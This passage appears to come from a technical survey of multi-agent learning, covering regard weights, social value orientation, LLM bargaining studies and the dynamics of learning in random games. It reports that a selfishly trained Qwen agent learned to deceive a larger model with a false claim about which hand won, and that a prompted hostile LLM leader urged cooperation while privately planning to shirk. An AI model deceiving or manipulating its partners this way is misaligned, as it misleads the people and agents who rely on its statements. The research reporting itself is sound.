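In larger groups, somebody has to accept the benefits of everyone else's goodwill. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle between 0° and 90°, borrowing the idea of social value orientation. An agent's reward was

own reward − w · |target angle − actual angle|

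where the actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and w is a fixed weight.

In formula C, an agent at 45° tries to raise the sum of the payoffs. The extra term here, however, is satisfied whenever the others earn as much as the agent does, whether everyone's payoff is high or low.

The agents played two games in groups of five, drawn from populations of 30. In HarvestPatch they collect apples, which regrow only while other apples remain nearby, so an agent that takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for good. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Some populations shared a single angle, while others had angles scattered around an average:

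| Population | HarvestPatch: group reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same. Populations of pure altruists earned far more than selfish ones, but a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest worked for them. This is a version of the doorway problem in which some agents learned to go through the door every time.

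McKee and colleagues attribute the better results of the mixed populations to diversity, but the evidence is stronger for a high angle short of pure altruism. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations' high average angle could be the cause instead. The two kinds of population can be compared directly only at 45°. At that angle, mixing added about 100 to the group reward in HarvestPatch, where the mixed populations had a standard deviation of 236, and 5 in Cleanup.

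They also examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher angles more often left the last apple alone, cleaned more of the river, and tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to collect. Overall, though, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

OpenAI used a related weight, called team spirit, in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. With team spirit τ between 0 and 1, each agent received

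(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

The average includes the agent itself, so the agent's own reward has a weight of 1 − 4τ/5 and each teammate's has a weight of τ/5. Dividing a teammate's weight by the agent's own gives the equivalent λ in formula A, τ/(5 − 4τ). A team spirit of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a λ of only about 0.17 towards each teammate, while a team spirit of 1 corresponds to a λ of 1.

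Team spirit is never negative, so it ranges only from selfish to fully shared interests. The opposition between teams in OpenAI Five came from a separate step, in which OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's reward. The teams therefore remained opposed at every level of team spirit.

### Communication as interests diverge

Agents can also help or hurt each other through what they reveal. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which a sender sees its own target, a point on a circle, and sends one symbol to a receiver. The symbols have no meaning until the agents learn to give them one. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round the circle, but the receiver sees neither target. The receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

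At b = 0° this is a common-payoff game. At b = 180° the two losses always add up to 180°, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Raising b moves the agents from shared to opposed interests, as lowering λ from +1 to −1 does, but by moving the targets apart instead of changing how much one agent cares about the other.

If the symbols carry no information, each agent loses 90° on average. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents at seven values of b, 30° apart. The lowest combined loss they could find rose roughly in proportion to b. Communication still helped at 90°, but at 120° it was erratic and made almost no difference, and at 180° the symbols were uninformative. The economists Crawford and Sobel had already shown in 1982 that messages can't be informative in equilibrium once interests diverge too far.

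The sender's incentives explain where the limit falls. A receiver that understood the symbols perfectly would go to its own target, leaving the sender with a loss of b. The sender would lose 90° if it revealed nothing, so it benefits from being understood when b is below 90° and would do better to send noise when b is above 90°. The payoff correlation Γ, taken over all the points the receiver could choose, also changes sign at 90°.

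Both agents could still gain when their targets are 120° apart, because a point halfway between the targets would leave each with an error of 60°, well below 90°. But a receiver that knows both targets has no reason to choose that point, and the game gives it no way to promise that it will.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 combinations of training settings at each b and reported the best, averaged over five runs. These results therefore show what the agents can learn when those settings are well chosen.

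Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried using a continuous number as the message. The combined loss fell further, but at 120° and 150° the receiver got close to its own target while the sender usually lost about b, more than it would have lost by revealing nothing. They call this manipulation despite the lower combined loss, and reserve "communication" for cases in which both agents benefit.

Adding the losses together hides how evenly they are split. At b = 120°, losses of 60° and 60° have the same sum as losses of 0° and 120°. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between training settings by the sum of the squared losses, which is 7,200 for the even split and 14,400 for the uneven one.

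The rules of a game can affect what agents learn as much as their motives do. In an earlier negotiation game, two selfish agents divided a pool of items, and Cao and colleagues reported that the agents failed to learn to communicate effectively. When Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game, the agent that moved first took nearly everything if neither could see the other's proposals. They then let each agent choose which parts of its proposals to reveal, and the first mover learned to hide all of them because doing so increased its reward.

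In a revised version, the game ended only when an agent repeated the other's last proposal. The first mover lost its advantage, and both agents now earned more when they could send messages. Their objectives stayed the same, with λ at 0 throughout.

### Language models that bargain

Language models already have a language to negotiate in. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each player. They exchange messages and then submit private proposals. If the proposals are incompatible, both players score nothing. Each player's reward was X + λY, where X is that player's own score and Y is the other's. The formula allows any λ from −1 to 1, but the experiments used only −1, 0 and 1.

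In each of up to ten training rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and Liao and colleagues trained the model further on the dialogues with above-average rewards. They also paid people to play with the models and collected 1,175 of these games.

| | λ = 0, before | λ = 0, after | λ = 1, before | λ = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward with a copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
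| Average reward with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreements with a copy of itself | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Agreements with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The rewards at λ = 1 look twice as high mainly because they count both players' items. Halving 12.1 gives about 6.1 per player, only slightly above the 5.8 that selfish copies earned. The best possible average was 7.5 per player in both cases. In this game, changing the agents' motive affected how much each player earned much less than learning to reach a deal at all.

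Liao and colleagues similarly concluded that the models had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but found little sign of better bargaining. In games with people at λ = 0 that ended in a deal, scores did not improve over the rounds. The objective did affect how the models talked. At λ = 1 their dialogues grew longer and they often told each other exactly what every item was worth to them, while at λ = 0 the dialogues became shorter.

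At λ = −1, training failed. Copies of the model agreed with each other more often, but the model did no better against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games with people. It had learned to propose what the other player should receive instead of what it wanted for itself. Two copies that made this mistake still submitted matching proposals, but the model's proposals did not match those of a player who followed the instructions.

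A strictly competitive version of this game gives a learner little to learn from. The reward is X − Y, so a player that expects to get less than its opponent does better to block the deal and score 0. Two perfect players would either split the value evenly or fail to agree, and both outcomes are worth 0. Rewards above zero were so rare that Liao and colleagues also trained on zero-reward games in which the two copies of the model had agreed. This taught the model to agree with itself, although the objective did not reward agreement.

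In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models newer than GPT-3.5, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If their requests add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to those requests.

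Piche and colleagues trained some Qwen agents on their own rewards (λ = 0) and others on the sum of both players' rewards (λ = 1), then paired them. They also trained a reciprocal agent with Advantage Alignment.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | λ = 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| λ = 1 | λ = 1 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| λ = 0 | λ = 1 | 50.6 | 17.5 |
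| reciprocal | reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| reciprocal | λ = 0 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| reciprocal | λ = 1 | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Two selfish agents both ask for all ten coins and end up with five each, whatever their hands. Two cooperative agents give nearly everything to whoever values it more. When a selfish agent is paired with a cooperative one, it earns only 0.7 more than it would in a cooperative pair, but its partner's reward falls from 49.9 to 17.5.

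The reciprocal agents avoid most of that loss. An agent's advantage measures how much better an action turned out for it than usual. During training, Advantage Alignment adds the other agent's advantage to the agent's own, with a weight that depends on the agent's recent results and is positive when they are good and negative when they are bad. The outcome resembles tit for tat, in which an agent cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. As with Levine's bargainers, a fixed λ doesn't capture this kind of reciprocity.

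The method isn't fully reliable. Piche and colleagues report that two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and an attempt with another model, Olmo 3, failed completely. They trained no agents at negative λ.

Selfish training also taught a model to deceive. A Qwen agent that trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. In some rounds the agent claimed that it deserved the coins because scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim.

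Newer training can also produce the bargaining skill that GPT-3.5 lacked. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained against a language-model seller learned to open with aggressive offers and still close most deals. At the competitive end of the scale, *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several ways of training Qwen models through zero-sum self-play, in games that include a negotiation over five types of resource. One of these methods, SPIRAL, calculates advantages separately for the two roles to keep the model's reasoning from collapsing.

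### Setting the weight with a prompt

A designer can also tell a language model how much to care about others. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in Port of Mars, a game about a settlement on Mars. Five players spend their time earning points or maintaining the shared port, and everyone loses if the port collapses. Each player's prompt explained social value orientation and assigned an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°.

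The −15° player averaged 10 points and spent about three blocks of time per round on the port, while the 60° player averaged 4 points and spent about seven blocks. When players could gain points by damaging the port, the −15° player did so 60% of the time and the 60° player 20%. The port survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when the players could not hold meetings.

A player at −15° is mildly hostile. The tangent is −0.27, so the player should give up a point of its own only if that makes the others lose nearly four points each on average. Slumbers and colleagues also ran groups with angles from −30° to 60°. These groups invested less in the port and shared points less equally. They often earned fewer points too, probably because the port collapsed more often.

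When Slumbers and colleagues made one player the leader, the port survived more often under leaders with low angles than under those at 30° or 60°. A −15° leader would urge everyone to put the port first while privately planning to contribute very little. The 60° player was already contributing close to its limit, so making it leader added little.

In a simpler comparison, *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) prompted language-model agents to be "proself" or "prosocial" and had them trade resources. The proself agents more often delivered less than they had promised and ended with resources worth 300 on average, compared with 343 for the prosocial agents.

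*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with real people in the Centipede Game. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes 75% of a pot, which ends the game, or passes. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, for up to six turns. If nobody takes the 75%, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Selfish players who reason backwards from the end should take the 75% on the first turn.

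Formula A predicts how much goodwill it takes to pass. On turn n, taking gives the player 30n and the other 10n. If the player passes and the other then takes, the player gets 10(n + 1) and the other gets 30(n + 1). Passing is better when

λ > (2n − 1)/(2n + 3)

This threshold rises from 0.2 on the first turn to 0.56 on the third and 0.69 on the fifth, so a moderately generous player should pass early and take later.

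Saponara and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5, with their reasoning modes switched off. Each prompt contained one of 56 sets of human answers to Murphy and colleagues' six-choice measure, and the resulting score and category. Models given higher scores were generally less likely to take the pot, and taking generally became more common on later turns. The one clear exception was the last turn of the version that could leave both players with nothing, where higher scores made taking slightly more likely. This makes sense because passing on that turn would hurt both players.

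The prompts brought the models closer to human behaviour. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of taking fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that could end with nothing, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version with equal shares. Even so, in the first version, an agent that tossed a coin on every turn matched people better than all but two of the prompted models did.

A model's weight is hard to determine without such a prompt. Saponara and colleagues gave the models the six-choice measure directly, and the scores changed with the order of the options and the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when asked what it preferred and as prosocial when asked to predict a person's choice. On average, the models' scores didn't predict how they played the Centipede Game.

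The weight may also depend on the situation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models language-model agents as balancing their own payoff against the group's total. Over repeated rounds, the estimated weight tends to drift towards maximising the total when the agents are in identical positions, but it doesn't reach that point when their positions are very different.

*ASTRA* (2025) describes a negotiation agent of the same name that deliberately adjusts the balance between its own payoff and its partner's. It puts a weight of about 0.9 on its own payoff with greedy partners, 0.5 with neutral ones and 0.3 with generous ones, and gives the rest to the partner's payoff. In formula A, these weights correspond to a λ of about 0.1, 1 and 2.3. The agent is therefore slightly friendly even to greedy partners, and it values a generous partner's payoff well above its own.

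## Whether learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic

Two agents that learn at the same time may settle on a pair of strategies, cycle through the same strategies, or keep changing without any pattern. To find out when each happens, researchers have had simple learners play large numbers of randomly generated games. Most of these studies describe a game by how closely the two agents' payoffs rise and fall together, rather than by λ.

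### From regard to payoff correlation

The payoff correlation Γ is the correlation between the player's payoff and the opponent's across all outcomes of a game. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, +1 in a common-payoff game and 0 when the two payoffs are unrelated.

Suppose the base payoffs are unrelated and equally variable. If both agents use formula A, each tuned payoff has 1 + λ² times the base variance, and the covariance between them is 2λ times the base variance. Dividing one by the other gives

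Γ = 2λ/(1 + λ²)

If only the opponent uses formula A, the player's payoff stays at u_P and

Γ = λ/√(1 + λ²)

| λ | Γ, both agents tuned | Γ, only the opponent tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Negative values of λ give the same figures with a minus sign. Two-sided tuning therefore puts most settings near the ends of the scale, while one-sided tuning under formula A keeps Γ between −0.71 and 0.71. One-sided tuning under formula C reaches both ends, because Γ then equals sin θ. For an opponent tuned by β, Γ is +1 or −1 at every setting except zero.

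### Random games with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two agents 50 actions each. They drew the payoffs for all 2,500 outcomes from a bell curve with a chosen Γ and then kept the game fixed while the agents learned. Each agent keeps a score for every action and updates it after each round:

new score = (1 − f) × old score + average payoff against the other agent's current strategy

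It then applies the logit rule to the scores, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(k × score). Here f is the rate of forgetting and k is the intensity of choice. (Galla and Farmer call them α and β.)

If play stops changing, each score levels off at the action's average payoff divided by f. The choice probabilities then depend on exp((k/f) × payoff), so any resting point is a logit equilibrium with inverse temperature k/f. Later papers call f/k the exploration rate. Agents with a high exploration rate forget quickly or respond weakly to their scores, so they play almost at random.

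With enough exploration, the agents reach the same resting point from any start, whatever Γ is. With little exploration, the result depends on Γ:

| Payoffs | What happens with little exploration |
|---|---|
| positively correlated | the agents settle, but where depends on how they started |
| roughly uncorrelated | the agents often go round in a cycle |
| negatively correlated | the strategies usually change chaotically |

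In the chaotic region, a tiny difference between two starting points grows until the two runs no longer resemble each other. An action may go almost unused for a long time and then suddenly be played often. In one run, the probability of an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs alternate between calm periods and bursts of large swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

Exactly zero-sum games are an exception, because with two agents and small learning steps, learning settles at any positive rate of forgetting. Chaos appears once the game moves away from pure conflict. The most complicated chaos occurred near Γ = −0.6, for reasons that Galla and Farmer say they do not understand. If the base payoffs are unrelated, Γ = −0.6 corresponds to λ = −1/3 for both agents, or λ = −0.75 for the opponent alone. A mildly hostile opponent can therefore be harder to learn against than a completely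 hostile one.

Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method based on past play. An agent could notice and exploit a simple cycle in its opponent's behaviour, but it would need an unrealistic amount of data to predict chaos in dozens of dimensions. But they tested only one family of learning rules. They also note that experiments with people suggest an exploration rate of about 0.03, which could put real learning in or near the chaotic region, although those experiments used games with few actions.

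The first version of Galla and Farmer's paper covered only Γ from −1 to 0. The version published in 2013 also reports a region with a huge number of stable resting points. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues calculated how much exploration it takes to leave this region. They found that the exploration rate needed for a single outcome rises with Γ and is highest in common-payoff games. Below this critical rate, agents with shared interests still settle, but they may settle on a poor equilibrium. Above it, they avoid the worst equilibria only because they play more randomly, which also makes them worse at exploiting the good ones. Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable choice but leave open which rate gives the highest payoffs.

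### Why hostility produces cycles

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) applies the same learning rule to games with two agents and two actions each. Heads or tails, one such game, shows the mechanism. Suppose both agents choose heads about half the time. In each round, an agent keeps a fraction 1 − f of its lean towards heads, then adds k times the other agent's lean if it wants to match, or subtracts that amount if it wants to mismatch.

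With a helpful opponent, the leans reinforce each other. They grow whenever k is greater than f, and both agents end up on the same side. With a hostile opponent, the player moves towards the opponent's lean while the opponent moves away from the player's, so the pair circles around the fair coins. Each round multiplies their distance from fair coins by

√((1 − f)² + k²)

The circle shrinks only if this is below 1, which means that k² must be less than 2f − f². With f = 0.1, the outcomes are:

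| k | Helpful opponent | Hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | both toss fair coins | both toss fair coins |
| 0.3 | both settle on the same side | both spiral in towards fair coins |
| 0.6 | both settle on the same side | both circle indefinitely |

The cycle in the last row comes from learning too fast. Halving both f and k, to 0.05 and 0.3, leaves the exploration rate and the equilibrium unchanged, but the agents now spiral in to the equilibrium. Galla and Farmer's result that learning settles in two-agent zero-sum games assumes small steps, so it is consistent with cycles in matching pennies. Without any forgetting, small steps don't make learning settle. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* studies this case and finds that learning is unpredictable in matching pennies but easier to predict when incentives are strongly aligned.

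Most two-action games never get this far. Pangallo and colleagues sort them into three classes. Coordination games, in which they include Chicken, have two equilibria without randomising. Discoordination games, such as matching pennies, have none. All the rest are dominance-solvable, meaning that at least one agent has an action that is better whatever the other does, which settles the other agent's choice too. When they drew payoffs at random, dominance-solvable games were the most common at every Γ. Counting the possible orderings of the payoffs gives the exact shares at three points:

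| Γ | Dominance-solvable | Coordination | Discoordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a Γ of about −0.69, close to the value at which chaos is most common in the fifty-action games. Yet selfish learners settle on defecting, because it is always the better choice. Γ can be used to estimate how often learning cycles or becomes chaotic across similar games, but it is little help in predicting what happens in a particular small game.

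Best replies can form a loop in more ways in a large game than in a small one. In a loop, the player's best reply prompts the opponent to switch, which prompts the player to switch again, until both are back where they started. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found that these loops predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge, and that they dominate in complicated, competitive games.

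A little common interest can stop play from cycling. In *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) gave the opponent the player's payoff in a randomly chosen share of outcomes and an unrelated payoff in the rest. That share equals Γ. They proved that, for any share above zero, agents who keep switching to their best replies almost certainly reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises, once the number of actions is large enough. The result may depend on how the payoffs are correlated, since formula A aligns them slightly in every outcome instead of making them identical in a few.

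### More than two agents

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the experiment to groups. Its Γ runs from −1 to p − 1, where p is the number of agents. This report divides that Γ by p − 1 to give the correlation between any two agents' payoffs. On this scale, a zero-sum game has Γ = −1/(p − 1), which is also the value of λ that makes a group's game zero-sum.

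When payoffs are uncorrelated, the exploration rate needed for a single outcome is

√(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.72 and the payoffs are scaled to allow for the number of actions. The rate is 1.65 for two agents and 4.95 for ten. With three or more agents, even zero-sum games become chaotic if exploration is low enough. Chan and colleagues found that in large groups the critical rate is close to (1 + Γ) times this expression, so common-payoff games need about twice as much exploration as zero-sum ones.

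These formulas assume an unlimited number of actions, and Sanders and colleagues could check them only roughly by simulation. A game with ten agents and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs, so in their five-agent simulations they could give each agent only four actions.

Large groups may be easier to train if each agent deals with only a few others. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, placed agents in a network where each played a separate two-agent game with every neighbour. The exploration needed for stability depended on the number of neighbours, not the size of the group. When 50 agents played a variant of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough if they were connected in a ring, but they needed a much higher rate if everyone played everyone. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) reports a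 similar pattern in random networks of 15 to 50 agents, where learning converged at low exploration rates only if connections were sparse.

### Mixing potential and harmonic games

Random games show how learning typically behaves, but for some families of games researchers can prove that it settles at every point between cooperation and conflict. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves this for fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules. Each agent assumes that the other will keep playing its actions in the same proportions as in the past, and chooses a best reply. Play converges if those proportions approach a Nash equilibrium.

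One of the two kinds of game the proof uses is the potential game, in which the same function of the outcome works for both agents. When either agent changes its action alone, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the function does. Every common-payoff game is a potential game, and so is the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the function can be 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Learners who keep increasing this function end up defecting, so learning in a potential game can lead to an outcome that is bad for everyone.

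In a harmonic game, such as matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, the players' incentives to switch actions form a cycle, and choosing every action equally often is an equilibrium. Candogan and co-authors showed that any two-player game is the sum of a potential game, a harmonic game and a remainder that doesn't affect anyone's choices. The split into common interest (T) and conflict (C) differs because it also counts payoffs that an agent cannot influence. For example, the prisoner's dilemma has a conflict part but no harmonic part.

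Fictitious play converges in potential games and in harmonic games, but not in every mixture of the two. Chen and colleagues proved that it does converge under one condition. Take a game that is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum or common-payoff game, which means that rescaling each agent's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that the agent can't influence turns it into one. Split the game into its parts, then recombine the potential part with weight w and the harmonic part with weight 1 − w. Fictitious play converges in the result for every w. (They call the weight λ.)

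The reason is easiest to see when both parts use the same table of payoffs, M. If the common-payoff part gives both agents M and the zero-sum part gives the player M and the opponent −M, the mixture gives the player M and the opponent

wM − (1 − w)M = (2w − 1)M

Multiplying the opponent's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change its best replies. The mixture is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game for every w below one half and to a common-payoff game for every w above it, so these intermediate settings are not compromises between the two.

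In the paper's worked example, each agent has three actions, the player's payoffs are 2Z and the opponent's are −3Z, where Z is a table of nine numbers. Leaving aside amounts that depend on only one agent's action, the potential part gives both agents −0.5Z, and the harmonic part gives the player 2.5Z and the opponent −2.5Z. The mixture is therefore

player: (2.5 − 3w)Z

opponent: (2w − 2.5)Z

The opponent's multiplier is negative throughout. The player's is positive when w is below 5/6 and negative when w is above it, so the game switches at that point from the zero-sum class to the common-payoff class. At exactly 5/6, the player has the same best action whatever the opponent does.

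The amounts left aside affect the agents' choices but not the game's class. If the player gets a bonus for one of its own actions, adding a matching amount to the opponent's payoff or subtracting it doesn't change the opponent's best replies, so the bonus fits either class. In the example, these bonuses matter so much near the switch that both agents already stick to one action before w reaches 5/6, and their behaviour doesn't change as the game crosses from one class to the other.

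When the condition fails, learning can cycle, as in a game Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1964. Two agents each choose one of three actions. Both get nothing if their actions match. Otherwise one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and a circular order like that of rock-paper-scissors decides who gets the 2. If they start with different actions, fictitious play cycles through the six outcomes in which their actions differ and never approaches equilibrium. The game's Γ is +0.5, so a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that learning settles.

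Adding regard for the other agent hardly helps learning settle. If both agents use formula A, the outcomes pay 2 + λ and 1 + 2λ instead of 2 and 1. For any λ strictly between −1/2 and 1, the agent with the lower payoff still does best to move to the next outcome in the same circle, so the cycle continues. At λ = 0.9, Γ is above 0.99. However, the agents earn more in the cycle than they would at the equilibrium, because they never match and so receive a combined base payoff of 3 per round instead of 2.

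### Coupling without regard

Selfish learners can also move towards cooperation if each one's behaviour depends on the other's internal settings. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied agents that can read each other's parameters, as if each had published its code. Each agent i adjusts a single number θᵢ, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + gθⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, θⱼ is the other agent's number and g is the strength of the coupling. (They write γ for g.) Each agent changes its own θ in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

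Starting near θ = 0, where both agents cooperate half the time, learning moves towards cooperation if g is greater than

(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S)

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold for g is 3/7, or about 0.43. At the midpoint, an agent that raises θ to cooperate slightly more loses 1.5 points per unit of added probability. But this also makes the other agent cooperate more, by g times as much, and each unit of that increase gives the first agent 3.5 points. The first agent therefore gains overall when 3.5g exceeds 1.5.

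An uncoupled agent with regard coefficient λ would make the same calculation with λ in place of g, because a unit of its cooperation gives the other agent 3.5 points. So at this starting point, coupling affects learning in the same way as regard, even though neither agent cares about the other's payoff. The value 3/7 falls between this game's equilibrium thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 because at the midpoint an agent faces a cooperator half the time and a defector half the time.

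The threshold gives only the initial direction. In this game, a pair that starts at the midpoint with g = 0.5 and stays symmetrical increases its cooperation to two thirds of the time and stops there. Todorov and colleagues therefore test separately whether full cooperation is an equilibrium, by fixing one agent at the cooperative end of its range and checking whether the other would gain by moving away from that end.

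Agents could also learn the coupling itself, using a small neural network. Those that started with a strong coupling reached high joint payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably discover the coupling. The method assumes that agents can read all of each other's parameters, which competing developers would have little reason to allow.

### Training across the whole range

Evenly spaced values of λ are a poor choice for training when both agents are tuned. If the base payoffs were unrelated, six of the nine settings in Tampuu and colleagues' Pong experiment would have a Γ of magnitude 0.8 or more. Γ reaches 0.5 at a λ of about 0.27, so most of the useful variation occurs when λ is close to zero. If the base payoffs are already related, it is better to estimate Γ from the outcomes.

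Changing λ also changes the size of the payoffs. Under two-sided formula A with unrelated base payoffs, the typical payoff is about 41% larger at λ = 1 or −1 than at 0. Learners that respond to the size of their scores then explore less, which can change their behaviour in a way that looks like an effect of regard. Dividing the tuned payoffs by √(1 + λ²) prevents this.

When Γ is positive, the main risk is that one training run reaches a good equilibrium and another a bad one, so each setting needs several runs from different starting points. When Γ is negative, a single run may never settle, and the final version of an agent may be no more representative than one saved an hour earlier. Testing versions saved throughout the run is more informative, and smaller learning steps may stop the cycling. Using the same exploration rate for every setting simplifies comparison, but a rate high enough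 to produce a single outcome in common-payoff games may hide differences between the other settings.

An opponent tuned by β avoids the middle of the scale, where the two-agent chaos occurs. These predictions all come from small learners that repeatedly play a game with a fixed payoff table, and deep networks in games like Pong may behave differently. Even in the simple models, learning can look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle. Sanders and colleagues saw this most often with long memories and slightly positive correlations. A researcher who stops a run early at a mildly friendly setting could therefore mistake slow learning for chaos.

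## Changing the setting during play

Tampuu and colleagues had to train a new pair of Pong agents for each of their nine values of λ. To change an opponent's attitude during a game, a designer needs a single agent that can play at any setting. When someone else controls the opponent, the player has to work out the setting from the opponent's moves.

### One network for every setting

One neural network can learn many settings if its input includes the setting. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built agents this way for simulations that train people. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of events, such as collecting a red item. Every training episode starts with new random weights. The network receives them alongside the screen image, so it learns what each action is worth under those weights.

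In one test, the opponent collected green, red and yellow items on an 8-by-8 grid while the player, a hard-coded program, went after the three red ones. The opponent's weight on items that the player collected ranged from −20 to 20, which covers both hostility and goodwill. Källström and Heintz tried the trained network at four settings and compared it with specialists, each trained for one setting only:

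| Setting | Weight on taking a red item | Weight on the player taking an item | Red items taken, one network | Red items taken, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 20 | −20 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Cooperative | 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Fair | 15 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 0 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The competitive and cooperative settings differ only in the opponent's regard for the player, which is λ = −1 in the competitive setting and λ = 1 in the cooperative one, with a red item as the unit. At λ = 1 the opponent gains 20 whether it or the player takes a red item, so it probably picks up only those on its way. The single network was less efficient than the specialists. At the competitive setting its games lasted 17.5 steps on average, compared with 14.2 for the specialist, and it sometimes ran out of time for the green and yellow items because it was chasing the player.

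O’Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied the method to Wolfpack, a game in which two predators hunt a prey on a 16-by-16 grid. A predator gets one kind of reward for a lone capture and another for a team capture, in which one predator catches the prey while the other is within three squares. It also loses a little for every step and every collision with a wall. Both predators learn at the same time, as follows:

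1. At the start of an episode, each predator draws its own weight for lone captures from five evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.97. Its weight for team captures is 0.97 minus that number.
2. At each step, the network takes in the last three images of the grid and the weights, and estimates the value of each move. The predator usually makes the best move but sometimes a random one.
3. The program multiplies the rewards by the weights, adds them up, and stores the result with the state, the move, the next state and the weights.
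4. After the episode, the network trains on 64 stored steps chosen at random.

After 80,000 training episodes, O'Callaghan and Mannion varied the weights and ran 250 episodes at each combination. The predators hunted together more often as the weight on team captures increased. This also held for weights between the five training values, for pairs with different weights, and when a third predator joined, although neither network had been trained with one. Drawing each predator's weights independently during training probably helped, since each had met partners of every kind.

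Specialists again did slightly better, but only after O'Callaghan and Mannion fixed a failure. When both predators ran the same specialist network, they often ended up in the same square, where each could see only one predator on the grid. They then made identical moves until time ran out. Two specialists from separate training runs did not get stuck.

The Wolfpack scale has no hostile settings. At one end a predator wants to catch the prey alone, and at the other it wants to catch it with the other predator, but it never gains from the other predator's failure. Both weights apply to the predator's own rewards, so the setting is not a regard coefficient. A hostile setting would need a negative weight on the other predator's captures, like the one Källström and Heintz used.

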